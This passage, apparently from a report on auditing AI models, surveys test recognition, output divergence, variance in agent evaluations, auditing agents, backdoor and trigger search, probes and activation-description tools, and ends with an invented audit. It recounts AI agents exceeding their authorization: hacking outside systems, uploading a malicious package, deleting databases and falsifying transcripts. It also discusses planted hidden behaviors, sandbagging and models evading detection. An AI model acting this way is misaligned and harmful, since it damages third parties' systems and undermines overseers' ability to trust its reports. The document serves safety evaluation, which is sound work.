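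Astra's runs contained 34 serious violations, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra also showed more test recognition, which might explain the improvement. OpenAI therefore looked only at tasks where neither model had voiced any, and Astra still had about 57% fewer violations. Voiced recognition is thus unlikely to explain the whole difference, but this comparison cannot rule out an effect from recognition that the models did not voice.

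The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite difficulty when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of danger, but the institute did not yet know whether this was the case.

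A more direct test is to change the recognition and see whether the behavior changes too. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used 200 prompts that small open models had strongly recognized as tests. They removed cues from the prompts and altered the internal activations associated with recognition. Together, the two changes reversed the models' behavior on about 71% of the prompts on average, more than either change alone. Recognition may therefore have a large effect on small models' behavior, but the models recognized these prompts unusually strongly, and altering activations can affect more than the intended property.

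The disagreement also affects how to read good results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. An auditor who takes this position needs some other evidence that could count in a model's favor, because otherwise no test result would be reassuring.

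### When models took real systems for simulated ones

In several incidents in 2026, Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

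In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning text repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Anthropic later showed the outputs the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of them to be real, while the model had clearly described only 1% as real during the incident. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model didn't address it for 27% of the outputs. But it attributed the remaining 72% to the simulation, so it was discounting evidence that it could interpret correctly in isolation.

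Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In one case in the table, an unreleased research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it noticed the name of a real company.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system added | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%; acted outside the exercise about as often as before (45%) |
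| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the system was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | Real company made to look fictitious | Never stopped |
| Research model | Own reasoning made to begin by stating that the environment was real | Always stopped |

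The research model's behavior depended decisively on whether the environment seemed real, at least when the statement about this appeared in its own reasoning. For Mythos 5, changing what the model wrote about the environment did not change what it did until the evidence was unmistakable. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed it. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that it had no authorization. An auditor who knows whether a model recognized a test therefore can't predict its behavior without studying that particular model.

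Anthropic acknowledges that the replays have limits. The altered evidence could not reproduce the original environment perfectly, and other language models graded the results. Some of the misbehavior may also have been a continuation of harmful actions from earlier in the transcript. The model's own recent actions do seem to have affected what it did next. A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

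Anthropic also rebuilt the scenario as a full simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was correct this time. The simulation cannot show whether they would also stop in a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from it.

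Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behavior this serious. None of them had combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added such a test, and now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low".

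## Long generations, where small differences grow

In Anthropic's replays, the actions that Mythos 5 had just taken influenced its next ones. Every language model has some tendency of this kind, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Let *s* be the text so far and *z*(*s*) the scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens. One step of generation is then

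$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s)/T\big), \qquad s \to (s, y),$$

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities, *T* is the temperature, and the chosen token *y* joins the end of the text.

When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a minute change in those scores can reverse their order. Under greedy decoding, the model then writes a different word and continues from there. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same model answered the same question on two computer setups. At one point, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on the first setup, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on the second.

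Suppose a perturbation changes the chosen token with probability 0.001 at each step. The model would look very stable in a test of single steps, but a 5,000-token answer would have only a 0.67% chance (0.999<sup>5000</sup>) of staying identical, and half of all answers would differ from the original by token 693. For half of the 5,000-token answers to stay identical, the probability per step would have to be below 0.00014.

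Many of these splits are harmless. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment that blanked out a small model's internal record of one word in a mathematics question. In 54.7% of cases, the new answer first differed from the old one at an ordinary word rather than a number, a name or a logical term. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4% of cases and the final answer in 23.0%. Most final answers stayed the same even though hiding a word throughout is a stronger disturbance than changing one token.

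Other tokens matter a great deal, and *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies those that trigger failures in mathematical reasoning. When researchers cut a failed solution just before the first such token and had the model continue from there 64 times, at least one attempt succeeded on every problem. Models can also recover unaided. In one solution that contained two of these tokens, the model wrote "But wait", corrected itself and reached the right answer.

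### The Lyapunov exponent

Physicists describe the growth of small differences with the Lyapunov exponent *λ*. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance *d*<sub>0</sub> apart, their distance after *K* steps is roughly

$$d_K \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda K}.$$

A positive exponent means that nearby paths separate exponentially. Chaos in the technical sense requires this separation and motion that stays within bounds without settling into a repeating cycle. In 1963 Edward Lorenz found such growth in a simplified model of the atmosphere. This growth limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, because better measurements extend the forecast only slightly. With *λ* = 0.1 and a starting error of 10<sup>−8</sup>, the error reaches size 1 after about 184 steps. A starting error a thousand times smaller delays this by only 69 steps.

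The definition does not carry over directly to text. It requires arbitrarily small differences, but the smallest change to a text is one token, so researchers perturb the model's internal vectors instead. If the model samples its tokens, both runs need the same random numbers, or they will separate even without a perturbation. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, adds that the state of the system is the whole text so far, which grows at every step and so never returns to an earlier value. An answer also ends after a finite number of tokens, but the exponent is defined as a limit over infinitely many steps. If a model decodes greedily and reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, it has finitely many possible states and must eventually repeat itself, though this may take too long to observe.

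### Chaos or only divergence

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the exponent in ordinary generation. Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the prompt's vectors in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, decoded greedily, and measured the distance between runs as they progressed. In about 90% of pairs, both runs first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states could shrink, which corresponds to a negative exponent. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. An exponential curve fitted these jumps poorly, so they also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference.

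They nevertheless interpret the results as a sign of chaos. One of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. They limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to, and at some intermediate limits the runs never separated. Once the altered prompt was outside that limit, the model was attending to identical tokens in both runs. In a chaotic system, the difference would have kept growing by itself. In the runs that did separate, the altered prompt seems to have slightly changed the computation at every step until one of those changes coincided with a near-tie.

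There is clear evidence of chaos in a different kind of loop. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) gave the model the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, as its next input instead of a single chosen token. This removes the discrete jump, so the exponent is well defined. It was positive over wide ranges of settings in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest model, Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them for processing. The two runs produced different text in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones.

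Jones warns that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system. On 256 school mathematics problems, a similar change of grouping altered 2.3% of a model's answers under ordinary greedy decoding and 21% under a published method that feeds averaged vectors back into the model.

Two other papers use the word "chaos" in different senses. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied rounding within a single pass through the network. Most of their microscopic changes had no effect, and a few caused sudden jumps. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "quasi-Lyapunov" measure, but its perturbation switches off some of the model's neurons, which changes the function instead of the starting point. Farid lists the exponent of ordinary generation as still unmeasured. The evidence so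 far supports divergence, often severe, but not chaos in the technical sense.

Generation can also become less sensitive as it continues. At low temperatures, models sometimes fall into a loop, repeating the same phrase. If the repeated token scores Δ higher than the only other likely token, the chance of leaving the loop at that step is about *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>. For Δ = 5, this is 0.7% at *T* = 1 and 0.005% at *T* = 0.5. In the small models that Farid tested, the gap widened with each repetition before leveling off. When the gap is that wide, a tiny perturbation has almost no chance of changing a token.

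### Rounding errors as a test

Computers also introduce small differences because they round the result of every operation. BF16, the 16-bit number format most language models use, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1. The order of addition depends on the hardware and on how the software divides up the work.

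Yuan and colleagues measured the consequences for four models under greedy decoding, which in theory always gives the same answer to the same prompt. They used twelve setups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and in the batch size (how many prompts the computer processed together). The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on two sets of mathematics problems.

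| | BF16 | FP32 (32-bit numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (30 problems) | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Share of problems whose answers diverged, MATH500 | over 90% | 2.2% |

Rounding errors in FP32 are about 65,000 times smaller than in BF16, a gap that 16 doublings would close. If differences between runs doubled every 100 tokens, the FP32 runs would be as far apart after 1,600 tokens as the BF16 runs were at the start. Reasoning models often write much longer answers than that, yet nearly all the FP32 answers stayed identical. So differences do not seem to show chaotic, exponential growth at anything near that rate before the first changed token.

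Users of a commercial model see the same effect without changing any hardware. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause is the load on the server (summarized in Willison, 2025). The number of other requests determines the batch size, which changes the order of the additions. Before this finding, a common explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The company's remedy is a set of batch-invariant operations, which give each request the same result whatever the batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers before the change and one after it.

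Batch-invariant operations remove only one source of variation, and Jones notes that differences between two types of GPU would remain. Yuan and colleagues propose storing a model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Either remedy makes a test repeatable, which helps an auditor reproduce a failure. But repeating an identical run gives no new information about the other answers users may receive.

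### Agents that end differently

An agent acts on its environment as well as writing text, so an early difference can change the files, web pages and error messages it later reads. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models, each with two sets of tools, on 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. With five attempts per task, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks every time and 52.9% at least once, so its result varied between attempts on 37.4% of tasks.

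A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. How much results vary depends on the model. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in three identical runs on 93% of database tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for two other models. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and the less consistent ones failed more often.

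Yet total scores vary little between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of 32 cases five times with one model. Half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rates of two models varied by about one percentage point across three full repetitions.

### Weather and climate

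As with answers to single prompts, a model's behavior in a single run can be unpredictable even when its rate over many runs is stable. Meteorologists can likewise estimate roughly how many days it will rain in Paris next July without knowing which ones. Over 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged between setups, but accuracy varied by only about one point. An auditor can therefore support a claim about a rate even if individual runs are unpredictable, provided that the tests sample from the conditions of actual use.

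Those conditions include settings that look like technical details, such as temperature. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An auditor who chose temperature 0 to make the results reproducible would have measured the wrong rate. The results would also still have varied, since Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation at temperature 0.

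Their single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points within each configuration, so an improvement of two points from one run of each agent may be pure chance. They recommend calculating the number of runs in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of the whole benchmark, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single-run score. The table assumes *s* = 1.5 points, a typical value in their data.

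| What the auditor wants to know | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Success rate on one task, to within 10 points | about 96 |
| Success rate on one task, to within 5 points | about 384 |
| Whether two agents differ by 2 points on a benchmark | about 9 of the whole benchmark for each |
| Whether two agents differ by 1 point on a benchmark | about 35 of the whole benchmark for each |
| Whether a failure rate is below one in 1,000 | 3,000 without a failure |

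Repeating the same tasks does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. If the 500 programming tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, one run of DeepSWE-preview with its better set of tools gives a success rate with a standard error of 2.1 points. Ten runs on the same tasks reduce this to 1.6, and no number of repetitions brings it below 1.5. Using those 5,000 attempts on 5,000 different tasks, one attempt each, would give about 0.7. Repeats are useful for studying a particular task or making a comparison on a fixed benchmark, but new tasks are better for estimating an overall rate.

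### When a single run matters

Averages are a poor guide when one action can do irreversible damage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

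If each run has a probability *p* of an irreversible action, the relevant risk is that at least one run includes it. To keep this risk below 1% over 10,000 runs, *p* must be below about one in a million. Confirming that by the 3/*m* bound would take three million clean runs. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which fails if one agent's deletion or faulty edit changes the conditions for every later run. Backups, or a rule that a person must approve deletions, can reduce the problem with less effort than further tests. If someone can restore a deleted database, the deletion does limited damage, and the average is informative again.

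## Audits that search or look inside

A random sample of prompts seldom includes the unusual conditions under which a model fails. Auditors can search for those conditions by revising their prompts in light of the model's answers. They can also go beyond a behavioral audit and examine the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. Both methods depend on some regularity in the model, and low average sensitivity alone does not provide it.

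### Agents that search for failures

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another. The auditor model starts from a seed instruction, such as a scenario in which the tested model finds private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. It writes a system prompt, then plays the user, reading each reply before deciding what to send next. It also makes up the output of any software tools. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other misbehavior. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

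The second version, from January 2026, has 181 seeds. Two auditor models each run every seed once, which gives 362 transcripts per tested model. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit a behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. The scores can therefore help compare models, but they don't estimate how often a model fails in use.

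The second version also makes tests harder to recognize. A classifier checks the auditor's messages for realism and can trigger a rewrite. The classifier and more realistic seeds together reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. Some models then took less initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that these models had probably missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among routine material. A model may therefore show no misbehavior in an audit only because it didn't notice the opportunity.

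In a later study, research fellows at Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Its audits then looked more realistic than transcripts from actual use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The tested models cheated on their tasks about as often as before, so the less realistic audits had probably not missed much cheating.

An auditing agent searches among situations rather than arbitrary strings of tokens. It can find a failure if someone could describe the conditions that cause it, and it will find the failure sooner if similar conditions also produce suspicious behavior.

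### Why search needs partial success

Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If each correct token makes the misbehavior measurably more likely, an auditor can find the tokens one at a time in at most 300,000 tries. If the model is instead a password function, whose behavior changes only when all three tokens are in place, partly correct guesses don't help the auditor, who may have to try up to 10<sup>15</sup> sequences.

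An auditor with access to the weights can search faster by using gradients. The gradient estimates how much each possible replacement token would raise a chosen score *f*, such as the strength of some internal signal. The estimate is linear, so it is useful only where the score changes fairly smoothly. Searches of this kind tend to produce gibberish. A method called evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) therefore also rewards text that a language model finds probable. For a text *t* of *n* tokens, it looks for a high value of

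$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the *i*th token and *λ* sets the importance of fluency.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal was to write fluent text that strongly activates a chosen feature. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a few directions from a large collection, each ideally standing for one concept. The paper improved EPO by having another model periodically rewrite parts of the text. For 97% of features, the best version produced a stronger activation than the strongest examples from a large body of training text. It also showed that the published description of one feature was misleading, because the feature mostly responded to the number "1".

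A search can reach a high score in an unintended way. In one task, EPO had to change a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It inserted nonsense that mentioned shingles and fever, which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely.

The methods did much worse at finding triggers. Graham and colleagues used models that gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and an older gradient method in 2.5%, a difference of one or two successes in about 50 attempts each. Neither method recovered a password of two or three tokens. Trying all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have found the one-token password, but there are about 65 billion two-token combinations.

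Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that an audit was under way. EPO again failed when it searched directly for prompts that produced wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe to detect the trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO maximize the probe's score. The resulting prompts produced the behavior in nearly 100% of cases. The probe's score presumably rose gradually as the text came to resemble an audit, which would have guided the search. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, and finding those is the hardest part of the problem.

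### Auditing games

When an audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether there was nothing to find. Auditing games address this by having one group plant a behavior in a model and another look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

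The successful teams had the weights and the training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts. This difference in access might explain the result, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors limited to prompts could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

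Human teams cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for automated auditors. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behavior from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each model, using a milder or a stronger method, not to admit to its behavior.

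Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | behavioral | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | behavioral | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | internal | 22.3% |
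| Many answers with a forced opening | behavioral | 51.6% |
| Many messages written by the model in the user's place | behavioral | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | behavioral | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

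One model was trained to give only positive feedback to anyone who claimed to work at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behavior, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the auxiliary model had the tested model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they were Anthropic researchers. The investigator then made the same claim and found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on the models trained less heavily against admitting it. The investigator had no gradual signal to follow, but training had left the trigger in the text the model tends to produce. A random password might not be exposed this way.

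With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat, but it identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Most of Petri's default seeds concerned sabotage, and the investigator used many of its prompts to pursue ideas taken from Petri. Steering models toward honesty by adding a direction to their activations also misled the investigator, because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehavior.

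The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against admission. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that received the stronger training. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These rates don't transfer directly to a real audit. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably find more. The scoring also does not penalize the nine other guesses, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

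### Planted and natural behaviors

A planted behavior may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on narrow examples changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes are geometrically concentrated, so an auditor can isolate the behavior by keeping only the strongest direction of each change in the weights. A behavior that emerges over months of varied training may be more diffuse, and there may be no earlier version of the model that differs only in that behavior. Accidental behaviors could be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has deliberately trained the model to deny them.

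The best evidence that the difference matters comes from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tested whether internal tools help predict if changing a prompt will change a model's behavior. This is the auditor's basic question about sensitivity. None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, even though similar tools had clearly helped in games with planted behaviors. Claude Fable 5 also tried overnight to optimize how the tools were used, but this did not change the result.

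The tools' output usually included both the behavior and the part of the prompt that the edit targeted. But for edits that changed the behavior, one of the tools explicitly identified that part of the prompt as a cause only 0.6% of the time. Knowing what a model represents while it answers is different from knowing how it would have answered another prompt.

### Reading a model's activations

Internal evidence is more useful for finding out what is happening in a run the auditor has already observed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. A developer can run such a probe on every conversation in deployment, without having to predict which prompts will cause trouble. This approach assumes that the internal signal looks much the same in new situations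 as in the examples used to train the probe. That is also a smoothness assumption, and auditors can test it only on cases they can produce.

A probe answers one question chosen in advance. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead describe activations in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector *h* into a description *z*, and the other, *R*, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the error

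$$\mathrm{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. To check one description, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words, rebuilt the vector from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model had been about to end a poem with "rabbit", but after the change it switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

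The method has led to findings that tests of outputs alone might have missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Finding such a cause also suggests which untested prompts will fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs that the model recognized tests without saying so, and these signs were more common in tests than in real conversations. Agents using the method could work out the objective in Marks's game without the training data.

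The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often get the theme right but invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early version whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes still classified the same activations better, so a description can be specific enough to identify an activation but omit what an auditor needs to know.

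*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured this on tasks that resemble audits, using NLAs trained on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen identified a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from the NLAs' descriptions than from the writer's text. So the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not report.

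All the tracked abilities improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, some declined even as the rebuilt vectors became more accurate. Rewarding true statements throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing so only for a short period at the end reduced false claims without making the descriptions much vaguer. No change to the method improved its ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is again a question about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

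Reading activations is also not enough to reveal a password. The auditor sees only the activations that the tested prompts produce, and the triggered behavior may leave no trace in them.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internals of models, announced that it now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that written reasoning may become less informative. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that turn activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defense. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many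 monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

Outside evaluators can use these methods only if a developer lets them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not test whether changing a prompt changed that model's behavior. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those that METR evaluated.

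In October Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The important details for an audit are whether such access includes records of real use, repeated runs of unreleased models, and activations.

### A worked audit report

The audit below is invented. It concerns an office assistant that looks up records. The behavior being audited is fabrication, which here means stating a result after a lookup fails, without mentioning the failure.

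| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One model version, with its usual system prompt, tools and temperature |
| Input distribution | Requests drawn at random from one month of use, with the lookup tool set to fail |
| Runs | 10,000 requests, one run each; 2 fabrications |
| Judge | A language model that caught 196 of 200 known fabrications; people confirmed both hits |
| Perturbations | 600 other requests, ten rewordings of each, one run per rewording; no fabrications |
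| Search effort | 20,000 runs by an auditing agent and 40 hours of expert work; one failure condition found |
| Failure condition | The request demands a number in a fixed format with no room for comments; 180 fabrications in 1,000 new runs |
| Internal evidence | A probe selected 300 further transcripts for people to read; no fabrications |

With two failures instead of none, the 3 in the 3/*m* bound becomes 6.3, which gives an upper limit of 0.063%. The judge's four misses in 200 are consistent with a miss rate of up to 4.6%, and allowing for this raises the limit to 0.066%. The 0.063% and 4.6% limits each have 95% confidence, so the combined limit of 0.066% has at least 90%. The calculation assumes that the known fabrications were no easier for the judge to catch than those in the test.

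The 6,000 reworded prompts count as only 600 independent tests, because each request appears in ten of them. None of the 600 requests produced a failure, so the auditor can conclude that at most about 0.5% of requests would produce a detected fabrication in any of ten such rewordings.

The search proves that a failure condition exists, and the fabrication rate under that condition was 18% in the new runs, give or take 2.4 points. If nine of the 10,000 sampled requests used the fixed format, they would account for 1.6 fabrications on average, which fits the two observed. But a company whose software sends every request in that format would see a rate more than 250 times the limit for ordinary use. If the search had found nothing, the auditors could have reported only that this agent and these experts found nothing with this budget.

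The probe supports no separate figure here, because nobody knows how many fabrications it misses. The report's claim is then:

> We have at least 90% confidence that, on requests like those in the sampled month, this version of the assistant fabricates a result after fewer than one in 1,500 failed lookups. When a request demands a number in a fixed format with no room for comments, the rate is about 18% of failed lookups. The audit does not establish a limit on the fabrication rate for other input distributions, for people who try to cause fabrication, or for secret triggers.
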